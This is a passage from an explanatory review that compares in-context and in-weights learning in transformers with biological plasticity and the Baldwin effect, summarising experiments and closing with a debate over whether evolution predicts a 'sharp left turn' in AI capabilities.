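The middle row could come from a network that combines the two strategies or from one that has learned neither, because, as Ku and colleagues point out, the score measures preference rather than performance. It would also be hard to use the score to identify the mixture of ICL and IWL that *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found in networks after ICL had disappeared.

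### Stable tasks and volatile tasks

The main results agree with the biological prediction. Stable tasks favoured IWL, and volatile tasks with reliable cues favoured ICL. One heading in the conference paper mistakenly says that stable environments favour ICL, but the text and figures show the opposite, as do Ku and colleagues' slides.

On the Omniglot task, cue reliability largely determined the score until α reached about 0.95. Reliance on the prompt then fell steeply as α approached 1. On the sine-wave task, reliance on the prompt fell as stability increased, again most steeply near 1, where even noise-free prompts made little difference.

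Part of this sharpness comes from the scale. A batch contains 128 questions, so if the program draws all characters equally often, each of the 1,623 comes up about once every 13 steps. The table shows how long a memorised label stays useful and how often the network could practise it in that time.

| Stability (α) | Steps until a stored label loses half its advantage over guessing | Questions about that character in this time |
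|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 5 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 55 |
| 1 | Never | About 3,900 in the whole run |

At α = 0.95, a label is half out of date by the time the network meets the character again. As α rises from 0.99 to 1, the time available for memorising grows from 69 steps to the entire run, so a gradual response to that time would look like a sudden drop when plotted against α. The drop also appears across separate runs, not within one. Each point averages three runs, which could hide a split between seeds like the one Lange and Sprekeler found near their boundary.

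The sine-wave results are harder to interpret because the update rule changes both the variety and the stability of the tasks. The rule averages old values with random ones, which keeps the wave close to the middle of its range. At α = 0, the phase can take any value, and no fixed curve predicts better than a flat line at zero. At α = 0.8, the phase typically stays within about 35° of its average, and one fixed curve removes 69% of the flat line's squared error. At α = 0.99, a fixed curve removes 98%. When α is high, a network can therefore do well with one memorised curve even if it never adapts to the changes.

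The evidence on task diversity suggests there would be less ICL in this case even if stability had no effect. The test also uses waves from the full range, so a network that had learned to use prompts only within a narrow range might appear to rely on its weights. The Omniglot task avoids this problem because changing α affects how long labels last but not how varied they are.

### Which strategy comes first

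The strategies also appeared in a different order on the two tasks. On Omniglot, networks relied on ICL early in training and then moved towards IWL, whereas on sine waves they began with IWL and ICL rose later.

But these curves come from different levels of stability, so they don't show by themselves that the task determines the order. The Omniglot curves come from runs in which labels never changed. Each curve has its own cue reliability, which affected how fast ICL declined. The sine-wave curves use α = 0.8 and several levels of noise, and the late rise is clearest where there was least noise. At α = 0.8, the effect of an old wave on the current one halves in about three batches, so a network cannot keep its weights up to date. In the early IWL phase, the network probably learns one average curve, which already removes most of the error. Learning to work out any curve from ten points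 takes longer.

Ku and colleagues explain the order by the cost of acquiring each strategy. They measure this cost by cumulative loss, formally called prequential codelength:

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | xₜ; θₜ₋₁).

Here P is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer yₜ for input xₜ, using the weights θₜ₋₁ from before it trained on that example. Each guess at a label that is 0 or 1 adds 0.69 nats to the total. With one prediction per step, a network that guesses for 2,000 steps and is then always right accumulates about 1,400 nats. One that guesses for 10,000 steps accumulates about 6,900, five times as much, even though both networks end up perfect.

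ICL had the lower cumulative loss on Omniglot, and IWL had the lower loss on sine waves. Ku and colleagues conclude that transformers first adopt the strategy with the lower cumulative loss, even if the other is better in the long run. This explanation risks becoming circular, because a strategy that a network learns quickly will have a low cumulative loss almost by definition. Testing it requires changing one strategy's cumulative loss in advance and predicting which strategy the network will adopt first.

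The experiment on the number of characters changes how hard it is to memorise labels without changing the type of task. With only 100 characters, there are fewer labels to memorise, and each one comes up more than once per step instead of once every 13 steps. IWL should then become easier to learn than ICL and appear first. It did so with stability at 0.999 and cue reliability at 0.95. Networks trained on 100 characters started with a low preference for the prompt, which then gradually rose. This reversal is good evidence that whichever strategy is easier to learn appears first.

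It also fits Nguyen and Reddy's finding that copying and memorising compete on speed, although their networks rarely learned to copy late. One reason may be that their labels were permanent, so a network that had memorised them stopped making errors. At a stability of 0.999, each label flips about once every 2,000 steps, so a network that relies on memorised labels keeps making errors it could have avoided by using the prompt.

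The training schedule may also have contributed to the late rise. Ku and colleagues reduced the learning rate over the course of each run, so networks must have become slower to correct outdated labels. This would favour using the prompt late in training, but it wouldn't explain why the number of characters changed which strategy came first.

### Why ICL survives when cues are perfect

Networks could keep a strong bias toward ICL even when Omniglot labels never changed and the labels in the prompt were always correct. This does not fit the usual biological prediction that plasticity disappears in a stable environment because maintaining it reduces fitness.

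Since ICL may have no such cost, Ku and colleagues suggest that when both strategies solve the task equally well, the choice may depend on which is cheaper to acquire or carry out. The task's own loss function supports this. If the labels in the prompt are correct with probability r, the lowest average loss that a network can reach from the prompt alone is

−r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

With permanent labels, memorising them could bring the loss down to zero, so this is also the most that IWL can still save:

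| Cue reliability (r) | Loss that IWL could still remove (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 1.00 | 0 |

When cues are perfect, a network that has mastered ICL makes no errors, so the prediction loss creates no pressure to memorise and the hiding effect is complete. Even 1% of wrong labels would create a small but steady pressure towards IWL, which may be why ICL declined at different rates for different levels of cue reliability.

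The sine-wave task also supports this explanation. In perfectly stable environments, IWL dominated even when prompts had no noise, so the two tasks ended differently despite both having perfect stability and perfect cues. Those two factors alone cannot explain the difference, but how hard each strategy is to learn can, if the first strategy to eliminate errors leaves none to drive learning of the other.

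Training networks on 100 characters with permanent labels and perfect cues would test this directly. In that setup, IWL should appear first and persist. The published test with 100 characters used slightly unreliable cues and slowly changing labels, so it doesn't settle the question.

The persistence of ICL is also less of a problem for biology than it first appears. *Divergence in rates of phenotypic plasticity among ectotherms* distinguishes maintenance costs, which an organism pays all the time, from production costs, which it pays only when it responds. Only maintenance costs would remove a plastic response that the environment never triggers, and biologists have had trouble finding them:

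- In *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity*, populations evolved 1.5 to 2.9 times the plasticity of their ancestors under rapid temperature fluctuations, yet grew about as well as before when the temperature was stable.
- *Phenotypic Plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana Is Fitness‐Neutral* reports no costs of plasticity in a small flowering plant across its experimental environments.
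- In *Plasticity predicts evolution in a marine alga*, 16 lineages spent 400 generations in a stable environment at normal carbon dioxide levels. Plasticity stayed the same in 12 of them and increased in the other four.

Simulations without a cost of plasticity give a similar result. In *Emergence of phenotypic plasticity through epigenetic mechanisms*, plasticity settled above zero even in constant environments, and it settled lower when costs were higher. The mismatch is therefore with theories that assume a substantial cost of maintaining plasticity, and that assumption clearly fails for transformers.

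Plasticity can disappear without such a cost if an organism stops using it. *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps* simulated a genetic switch that turns fat production on or off according to the environment. In a constantly fatty environment, the switch's other setting went unused, so selection did not preserve it and random mutations soon damaged it. But a transformer on the Omniglot task never stops using its prompt. Even when labels are permanent, the question changes from one prompt to the next, and the network must copy 0 in some cases and 1 in others. Training therefore corrects any damage to ICL as long as the network relies on it.

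### A shared problem, not a shared mechanism

Ku and colleagues say their analogy concerns function, in that organisms and transformers both have to cope with environments that are more or less predictable. The paper reasonably doesn't claim that gradient descent works like genes or development. Any process that reduces average error well enough, whether selection or gradient descent, should come to use reliable cues and store stable facts. The successful predictions therefore show that training responds sensibly to predictability, but they are weak evidence that training and evolution reach this result in similar ways.

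The route matters more for the order in which the strategies appear and for whether ICL survives when cues are perfect. Stability and cue reliability did not predict either on their own, so Ku and colleagues also had to consider how hard each strategy is to learn. Something roughly similar happens in Hinton and Nowlan's evolutionary simulation, where learners appear first because a genotype that can learn the right network is much easier to find than one that already specifies it.

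The experimental setting also resembles a population of organisms more than it resembles language-model training. Every prompt in a batch shares one environment, which drifts over time. A language model's batch usually mixes unrelated documents, so the variation is mostly between documents. Rules of grammar hold across nearly all of them, while the name of a story's main character may hold for only one. The biological prediction would be IWL for grammar and ICL for the name, but these experiments did not test a network that had to learn both at once.

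Ku and colleagues did not test for a Baldwin effect. When cues were imperfect, their Omniglot networks went through the effect's two stages in the right order, with in-context learning (ICL) first and in-weights learning (IWL) later. But the study leaves open whether the early ICL made the later IWL easier to acquire.

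## Whether one learning strategy helps another to form

Part of the Baldwin effect is the claim that a population that can learn a trait should evolve the inborn version sooner than one that cannot. The equivalent claim for transformers is that early ICL speeds up later IWL. Ku and colleagues leave for future research whether early ICL might act as a scaffold for storing the solutions to complex tasks. The order in which the strategies appear can't show whether one helps the other to form. Two experiments are relevant, although neither was designed to test the Baldwin effect, and their results suggest different answers.

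### In-context learning that fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was the first full report of transient in-context learning (ICL). In earlier work, ICL had faded when some prompts contained no useful example, so the network had to memorise labels anyway. Singh and colleagues found that ICL also fades when every prompt contains the answer.

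Singh and colleagues trained networks on prompts that showed eight labelled characters and then a new one to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the new one, and each of the 1,600 classes kept its label throughout training, so a network could either copy the label from the prompt or memorise it. Earlier experiments with this setup had stopped after 500,000 steps, while in-context learning (ICL) was still rising. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on a test that required ICL peaked and then fell, even though the training loss kept falling.

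In-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL) may compete for space in the network. Wider networks kept ICL for longer. Extra width helped networks trained on data that required IWL, but did not consistently help those trained on data that required ICL. The wider networks therefore probably kept ICL because it faced less competition, not because they were better at it. Penalizing large weights in the layers that probably store labels also helped ICL last, but penalizing them only in the attention layers did not.

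*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports the same rise and slow decline in another classification task when training used 4, 8 or 16 sets of classes. With only two sets, the network seemed to go straight to IWL.

### A final strategy that uses both

Singh and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a network small enough to analyze in detail. It had two attention layers with eight heads each, and none of the other layers of a standard transformer. The training data contained 12,800 classes of handwritten characters, including flipped and rotated versions, with 20 drawings of each. Each class kept the same label throughout training. A prompt showed two labelled drawings and then a new drawing from one of the same two classes.

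A hybrid strategy, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), eventually replaced ICL. The network takes the pairing of character and label from its weights, but it can give the right label only if that label appears somewhere in the prompt.

Four tests distinguish the strategies. Suppose that in training, character A always has label 24, B has 25 and C has 7. The table shows how each strategy would label a new drawing of A.

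| Test | Examples in the prompt | ICL | Pure IWL | CIWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | A: 0, B: 1 | 0 | Guess | Guess |
| IWL | B: 25, C: 7 | Guess | 24 | Guess |
| CIWL | B: 24, C: 7 | Guess | 24 | 24 |
| Flip | A: 25, B: 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

On every test except the IWL one, Singh and colleagues counted only the two labels in the prompt as possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. ICL dominated early in training. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network had both strategies, and the flip test showed the balance moving towards CIWL. By the end, the network scored 98.7% on the CIWL test. On the IWL test, where it had to choose among all 12,800 labels, it scored only 0.08% even after much longer training, compared with 0.008% for guessing.

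This is at most partial assimilation. Waddington's final lines of flies mostly developed the selected trait without heat, but this network still needs to find the label in its prompt.

### One copying layer with two uses

ICL and CIWL both end with second-layer heads that attend to one of the labels in the prompt and copy it. They differ in what the first layer adds at the label's position. During the ICL phase, first-layer heads attend to the previous token, so each label's position contains information about the character before it, as in an induction circuit. Later, in the CIWL phase, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe that these heads convert each label into something like a typical drawing of its class, although they could not verify this directly. In both cases, the second layer can attend to the label that best matches the new drawing.

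Singh and colleagues tested this account by combining layers from different points in the same training run. They gave each saved checkpoint the second layer from the end of training, when CIWL was dominant. After the initial flat period, this made little difference, and ICL still rose and fell at the usual times. When they held the first layer fixed from a chosen checkpoint onwards, the balance between the strategies stopped changing. The switch from ICL to CIWL therefore happened almost entirely in the first layer.

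The final network depended heavily on this first layer. Removing its contribution to the second layer's keys, which determine where the heads attend, lowered accuracy on the CIWL test from 98.7% to 57.5%. Removing its contribution to the values, which are the information the heads copy, lowered it to 59.3%. Yet CIWL doesn't require the circuit it shares with ICL, because a network with only one layer learned CIWL just as well from the same data and never developed ICL.

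### How the later strategy helps the earlier one

ICL can be slow to develop even when no other strategy works. Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels for every prompt so that the network could not memorise them, and training stalled on a long plateau. When they copied in the second layer from a network that had finished ordinary training and froze it, the new network learned ICL quickly.

That second layer had already been through an ICL phase, which might have made it useful. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues trained another network only on prompts like those in the CIWL test, where ICL cannot work. They then took its second layer from different points in training and used it to teach ICL to new networks. Layers taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training worked. Earlier ones had probably not formed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialised.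 A half-formed version of the eventual strategy can therefore provide part of the mechanism for ICL.

The same strategy, once fully formed, blocks ICL. When Singh and colleagues switched the CIWL-only network to ordinary prompts early in its training, ICL appeared for a while, but it never appeared when they switched the network later. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that the statistics of the training data govern the competition between ICL and IWL.

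Here, the permanent strategy helps the temporary one to appear, whereas in the Baldwin effect a temporary strategy helps a permanent one to evolve. The closest parallel among the evolutionary simulations is Todd and Miller's, where agents without feedback need some inborn clue before they can learn which colour means food.

### Why ICL appears and then fades

Singh and colleagues built a minimal model with four trainable vectors. It is easiest to follow with single numbers. Let a be the part of the network that only ICL uses and d the part that only CIWL uses, while b and c are shared. Each has a target of 1, and the loss is

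((1 − abc)² + μ) × (1 − dbc)² + αa²d².

The first two terms are multiplied because either strategy can do the task. The constant μ leaves some error when the network relies on ICL alone, and α sets the penalty for keeping both strategies. With both constants at 0.1, as in the main simulation, and the shared parts complete, the loss is:

| Strategies present | a | d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
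| ICL | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| CIWL | 0 | 1 | 0 |

ICL removes most of the loss, but the remaining loss of 0.1 keeps pushing d upwards. As d grows, the penalty pushes a back towards zero. In the full model, d has 160 components and each of the others has 20, so d takes longer to learn and ICL emerges first.

The help comes from the shared parts. If all four numbers start at 0.1, both strategies push b and c upwards, so b and c initially grow about twice as fast as they would with ICL alone.

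Singh and colleagues chose the constants and vector sizes to produce this pattern, so the model shows only that its ingredients are enough to explain transience. A better test is the model's new prediction that ICL should persist if μ is zero, because it then leaves no error. In the original task, ICL had to match the new drawing to a different drawing of the same character, which may have been slightly harder than matching it to a fixed label. Singh and colleagues therefore made the example in the prompt identical to the new drawing, and ICL persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network, but ICL fades so slowly there that some remained even in the ordinary run.

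This is the same hiding effect that may explain why ICL persisted with perfect cues in the Omniglot networks of Ku and colleagues.

### Whether early ICL helps IWL

An appendix to the 2025 study comes close to testing the Baldwinian prediction. Singh and colleagues trained the two-layer network on ordinary prompts but prevented its first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, which blocked ICL but still allowed CIWL to develop. CIWL rose along nearly the same curve as it had without the restriction, so early ICL was not necessary for CIWL and did not obviously speed its development.

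ICL may even have set CIWL back a little. In the minimal model, CIWL briefly gets slightly worse just as ICL nears completion, and Singh and colleagues then found the same setback in the real network.

But there is little reason to expect much of a Baldwin effect on this task, because the network can store the labels one at a time and becomes more accurate with each one. Hinton and Nowlan expected learning to help only where partial solutions would otherwise give no advantage.

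Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, studied a task more like that. A model had to translate strings from the first of six invented alphabets to the last in five steps, each with its own phrasebook for converting pairs of characters. The text also shifted by one position before every step, so each output character depended on ten input characters. The model was trained only on the final output, and knowing one phrasebook is of little use without the others.

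Zhu and colleagues first trained a language model with three billion weights to translate using whatever phrasebooks appeared in its prompt. They then trained it on one fixed set of phrasebooks and tested it with none in the prompt. Some runs included the relevant rules in the training prompts, with a random selection left out, while others included no rules. With the rules, the model needed about a tenth as many examples to learn the translation. The rules did not help if they were incorrect or if the model had never learned to use them.

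This seems to happen because the prompt lets the model learn one rule at a time. When only one rule is missing, an error in the output gives fairly precise information about that rule. In a simplified model, Zhu and colleagues found that the gradient identified a missing rule less reliably as more of the others were left out. They also proved that without rules in the prompt, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of translation steps. With a search method that drops one rule at a time, the number of examples grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. Their proof for gradient descent covers only two steps.

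The hiding effect appears here too. The model stored a rule only if leaving it out of the prompt increased the loss. When every prompt contained all the rules needed for the translation, the model did not learn to translate without them.

This is the best evidence that using context can speed up storage in the weights, but Zhu and colleagues arranged much of the process. They taught the model to use phrasebooks in advance and then put the relevant rules in its prompts. Leaving out a random 20% of them throughout training was enough for the model to translate perfectly with no phrasebook, so they did not need a careful schedule for removing the rules. Ordinary text also states a fact in some places and assumes it in others, so something similar could happen in language-model training.

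Two learning processes can also help each other within one task. In a linear-regression experiment, *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) repeated part of the data so that the network learned some of its weights sooner. This made attention to the relevant tokens rise earlier, which helped the network learn the remaining weights faster. However, attending to the relevant tokens is only one part of ICL.

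### What a direct test would need

A direct test would be to train matched networks from scratch, with ICL allowed in some and blocked in others, and count the training steps each needs to acquire IWL. The Baldwinian prediction is that the blocked networks will need more steps. If they need fewer, that would suggest that the hiding effect, or competition for space, outweighs any help from ICL.

The stored solution should be hard to find in parts, as in the translation task, and some prompts should lack the information needed for ICL so that training continues to reward storage. The experiment should measure accuracy on prompts without that information. The flip test would be misleading because it measures whether a network relies on its weights or on the context, and a network blocked from using ICL would rely on its weights from the start, even if it was learning more slowly.

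It is difficult to block ICL without also interfering with IWL. Şahin and colleagues used the HAPAX method to suppress copying. It ignores errors on repeated tokens, but a network could also use those errors to learn to store information in its weights. After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model's overall loss was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for an ordinary model and 2.70 for one that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Singh and colleagues instead restricted attention, which keeps every token in the training signal.

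That restriction could still slow IWL for reasons unrelated to ICL. Researchers could check this with a second pair of networks, one restricted and one not, whose prompts never contain useful information. If the restriction delayed IWL by 60% with useful prompts but only 10% with useless ones, most of the 60% delay would come from losing ICL.

Researchers could also block ICL at different points in training. If ICL helps IWL to form, blocking it early should delay IWL more than blocking it late.

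Another way to test whether in-context learning (ICL) affects in-weights learning (IWL) is to strengthen ICL, but stronger induction heads don't guarantee better ICL. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed repeated strings of random tokens into the training text of language models with up to a billion weights. Induction heads became more active, but the models did not consistently get better at learning from examples in the prompt. Removing the most active induction heads did the most damage in models trained only on natural text. A test that strengthens ICL would therefore have to check that the network relies on ICL before attributing any change in IWL to it.

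## Selection and gradient descent compared as outer loops

When an animal dies, what it learned is lost, and its genes hold no record of its experience. What a language model learns in context is also lost when the text ends, but in training the weight update uses the same text. Training can therefore store a fact in the weights whether or not the model ever learned it in context. Baldwin had to explain how a learned trait could become inborn without any direct route from experience to heredity. In-weights learning (IWL) has a direct route from the training text to the weights, so a network that first uses in-context learning (ICL) and later IWL may not have gone through anything like the Baldwin effect.

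### What passes from one outer step to the next

The table compares four of the outer loops. "Baldwinian starting weights" refers to the experiments of Fernando and colleagues.

| | Hinton and Nowlan's simulation | Baldwinian starting weights | MAML | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Alleles, among 1,000 organisms | Starting weights, among the networks in a population | Nothing: there is one set of starting weights | Nothing: there is one set of weights |
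| What passes to the next outer step | The parents' alleles, recombined | The parents' starting weights, mutated | The starting weights, adjusted | The weights, adjusted |
| What each outer step gets from the inner loop | One fitness score per lifetime | One fitness score per lifetime | The effect of every weight on the loss after learning | The effect of every weight on the error at every token |
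| Cost of learning | Each guess lowers fitness by 0.019 | In the cheetah tasks, reward lost while learning | None, if only the final loss counts | Errors made before the model has read enough |
| Whether tasks repeat | The right network never changes | New sine waves each generation, but the same two running directions | New tasks from one family | Grammar and common facts recur, but many details of a text do not |

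The largest difference is how much information each outer step receives from the inner loop. Selection receives a single fitness score for an organism's whole lifetime. Gradient descent receives a separate signal for every weight, so it can strengthen one part of a mechanism as soon as that part has even a slight effect on the error.

### How selection can follow a gradient

Despite this difference, selection can move a lineage in the same direction as gradient descent. *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* (Grimmer, 2026) derives this from mutation and selection alone.

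A genotype in this model is a list of continuous numbers φ, which could be a network's starting weights. In each generation, selection multiplies the number of individuals with genotype φ by their fitness F(φ). Mutation then adds a random number with mean zero and variance μ² to every gene.

Consider a group of relatives whose genes follow a bell curve with mean m and a small variance σ². If log fitness is nearly a straight line across the group, multiplying the bell curve by F moves it uphill without changing its width. The new mean is

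m + σ²∇log F(m).

Selection changes a group's mean gene values by a step of gradient ascent on log fitness, with the group's genetic variance as the learning rate. If the standard deviation of a gene is 0.1 and log fitness has a slope of 3, the mean rises by 0.1² × 3 = 0.03. Doubling the standard deviation makes the step four times as large. The mean moves uphill because individuals on the uphill side leave more descendants, and no individual has to calculate a gradient.

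Mutation widens the group in every generation, and eventually log fitness is no longer nearly straight across it. Grimmer therefore picks a narrower subgroup at random and follows only its descendants. The subgroup's mean usually differs a little from the group's, which adds noise to the step. The variance of this noise has to be

w² = μ² − (σ²ₙₑₓₜ − σ²),

where σ²ₙₑₓₜ is the variance of the subgroup. With this amount of noise, adding up all the possible lineages, weighted by their accumulated fitness, gives back the whole population.

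Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, mutated all the weights of a single network at random and kept each mutation with a probability that depended on the change in loss. As the mutations become very small, this process becomes gradient descent plus random noise.

That equivalence holds for the average over many runs and does not imply that the two methods are similarly efficient. If the procedure keeps only mutations that do not raise the loss, each attempt moves the weights an average of about 0.4σ in the direction of steepest descent, where σ is now the standard deviation of the mutation to each weight. In a network with a million weights, the whole mutation is about 1,000σ long, so nearly all the movement in a single run is random. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated schemes, such as those with populations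 of communicating networks, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms in one form: a force towards better performance, a rescaling of that force, a bias such as momentum, and noise. But a form this general fits algorithms that behave quite differently. In *Direct From Darwin* (2026), Grimmer shows that Adam, perhaps the most widely used optimiser in deep learning, does not fit the evolutionary derivation. Adam's momentum keeps the weights moving in the direction of earlier gradients even when the current gradient is zero, whereas a lineage under no selection can only drift. Grimmer's modified version of Adam uses past gradients only to amplify selection that is already present.

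### A fitness function that rewards fast learning

The derivation applies to any smooth fitness function, so it does not by itself explain why learning evolves. For that, Grimmer adds a simple model of childhood death. A young bird faces N tasks in a row, such as spotting a predator. It learns from each one, and each failure kills it with probability ε. All survivors have the same expected number of offspring. If fₙ is the probability that the bird fails task n, its log fitness is

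log F = Σₙ log(1 − εfₙ).

This sum has the same form as the objective of MAML++, a later variant of MAML that counts performance throughout learning, whereas the original counts it only at the end.

Suppose each failure is fatal 2% of the time, and two birds end up equally skilled, one after 10 failures and the other after 40. The fast learner's chance of surviving is 0.98^10, or 82%, and the slow learner's is 0.98^40, or 45%. The two birds would score the same under MAML's objective. If birds can reproduce throughout life, early failures matter even more because they take away more opportunities to breed.

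The formula also connects childhood death with language-model training. If ε is 1, every mistake is fatal, and log fitness becomes the sum of the log probabilities of the right answers. Language-model training maximises the same sum, with each token as a task. Ordinary training therefore rewards a model for learning quickly within a text, although nobody designed it as meta-learning, but it rewards the model just as much for knowing the answer from the start. Grimmer likewise argues that in evolution the fitness landscape determines how much becomes inborn and how much the animal has to learn.

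### What the derivation leaves out

Grimmer's result that a lineage follows a noisy gradient depends on several assumptions:

- Reproduction is asexual.
- Genes are continuous, and mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- An individual's fitness does not depend on how common its genotype is.
- Log fitness is close to a quadratic function across the group, and the group is narrow enough that its variance multiplied by the curvature is much less than 1.

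The childhood model also assumes that fertility is constant, that everyone in a generation faces the same tasks, and that learning does not depend on which random guess an individual made. The last assumption fails for Hinton and Nowlan's organisms, which keep whichever settings they guessed correctly.

Which genotype wins can depend on whether all members of a generation face the same tasks. Suppose that genotype A always has a 50% chance of surviving, while B has a 90% chance in wet years and a 10% chance in dry ones, and that wet and dry years are equally common. Over one wet and one dry generation, A's numbers shrink to 25% and B's to 9%, before counting births. If instead half of each generation lives in wet places and half in dry ones, A and B do equally well. A language model's loss averages logarithms, so it would favour A in both cases. In this respect, a batch of unrelated documents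 acts like a series of different generations rather than one generation spread across different places.

A large population can search in many places at once, while a single network trained by gradient descent occupies only one point at a time. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer imagines a maze in which fitness is the same along every corridor, zero in the walls and higher beyond the exit. The corridors have no gradient to follow, so a single lineage has to wander out by chance. But mutation spreads a population along every corridor, and the population gets out as soon as its fastest lineage does.

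This advantage depends on the population being large. Grimmer treats the population as a continuous distribution, in which even the rarest genotype is present. In Santos and colleagues' simulation without learning, about one individual in a million starts out perfect, with 20 times the fitness of the rest. In a continuous population without recombination or mutation, perfect individuals would outnumber the rest after five generations, since 20^5 is 3.2 million. A population of 1,000 would probably start with no perfect individuals.

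**Recombination** mixes the genes of separate lineages, so a population can't be treated as a sum of independent lineages. It can break up a good combination of genes, as it often does in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, or bring together useful mutations that arose in different individuals.

A needle-shaped fitness landscape, such as the one in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation without learning, has no useful slope except at the needle itself. The simulation's genes are also discrete, so it has no gradient in the ordinary sense. Learning creates a slope, but a calculation with continuous probabilities shows that the slope is still steep.

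### Twenty choices and a thousand tries

As an illustration, suppose that a network has to make 20 independent choices and gets credit only if all of them are right. Each is right with probability p, which the outer loop can raise gradually. One try succeeds with probability p^20. If the network can make 1,000 tries and recognise success, it succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p^20)^1000.

The table also gives the slope of each curve, or how fast success rises with p. This slope is the signal an outer loop can use.

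| p | Success with one try | Success with 1,000 tries | Slope with one try | Slope with 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.00004 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.00004 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 1.2 |
| 0.70 | 0.0008 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| 0.97 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 11 | Almost 0 |

At p = 0.6, the extra tries make the slope nearly 1,000 times as large, so an outer loop can follow it from a much lower p. But they do not make the rise more gradual. Success goes from 10% to 90% over a range of about 0.1 in either case, as p goes from 0.89 to 0.995 with one try and from 0.63 to 0.74 with 1,000. The hiding effect begins just after the rise. At p = 0.8, a fifth of the choices are still wrong on any one try, but there is hardly any slope left for the outer loop to use in correcting them.

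Suppose also that the outer loop raises p at a rate equal to the slope, starting from 0.6. Success then passes 50% about 900 times sooner with 1,000 tries than with one. But each outer step now uses up to 1,000 tries, so learning reduces the number of outer steps while requiring about the same total number of tries. This fits Hinton and Nowlan's claim that a learning trial can be worth nearly as much as a new organism.

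The plateau comes from the all-or-nothing score. If the outer loop used the logarithm of the chance of success on one try, 20 log p, the slope would be 33 at p = 0.6 and 21 at p = 0.97, with no flat stretch. A language model learning to predict a 20-token answer is scored this way, because each token contributes to the loss separately. The calculation is therefore a poor model of how induction heads emerge, where the plateau comes from parts that are useful only together. It is a better model of reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer.

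### Objections to reasoning from evolution

Some writers on AI safety have used human evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI capabilities that would cause existing safety methods to fail. Evolution built human brains slowly, but human abilities then grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards. Training might similarly produce a learner inside a model, and that learner might soon improve much faster than training can improve it.

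Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the jump in human capabilities had a cause that AI training lacks. In most species, what each generation learns is lost when it dies. At two brain updates per second, a person makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, much less of this learning was lost. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, the jump did not require individual brains to improve suddenly.

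Pope argues that AI progress would speed up sharply for the same reason human progress did only if a developer created an inner learner, gave it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer loop, and let it run without supervision. Developers have little reason to do this. MAML used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's computation. Pope thinks AI progress could still speed up sharply for other reasons, such as AI systems contributing to AI research.

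Critics reply that humans were not the first animals to pass on more than genes. Parents in many species teach their young or leave them an altered environment, as beavers do with dams. If such inheritance was common long before humans, it is less clear that gaining one form of it explains the human jump.

Pope's argument is strong against using human history to predict a jump in AI capabilities, but weaker against the simulations, which have no culture. Hinton and Nowlan's population improves rapidly even though organisms don't pass on what they learn, because successful learners multiply exponentially. Pope also sees no reason to expect a general tendency towards sharp gains in inner learners. Induction heads are at least one such gain, but experiments on transformers explain them without appealing to evolution.

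In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) instead compares the genome to the code that programmers write, learning during life to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. In this comparison, evolution corresponds to the engineers' work rather than to any part of training.

One of Byrnes's reasons is that an outer loop learns little if its inner loop is slow. An AI system that needed months to build an understanding of the world would give the outer loop only a few results, perhaps dozens of bits of information. That might be enough to tune a few settings but not to invent a learning algorithm. This objection does not apply to ICL, because a model can process a prompt in seconds and training can use the errors from billions of tokens. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3, an early large language model, was in some sense a learning algorithm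 found by automated search, but he did not think this kind of learning would be enough for human-level AI.

Byrnes also argues that the more an inner learner knows at the start, the weaker the training pressure on it to learn. Evolution largely avoids this problem because the genome is too small to hold an adult's knowledge. It contains less than a gigabyte, while the human neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses. A language model's weights can hold a great deal of knowledge, so training has to produce both knowledge and the ability to learn.

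The experiments on task diversity and transience largely support Byrnes here, but training still produced a learner in them when the tasks were varied enough.

### The case for comparing them

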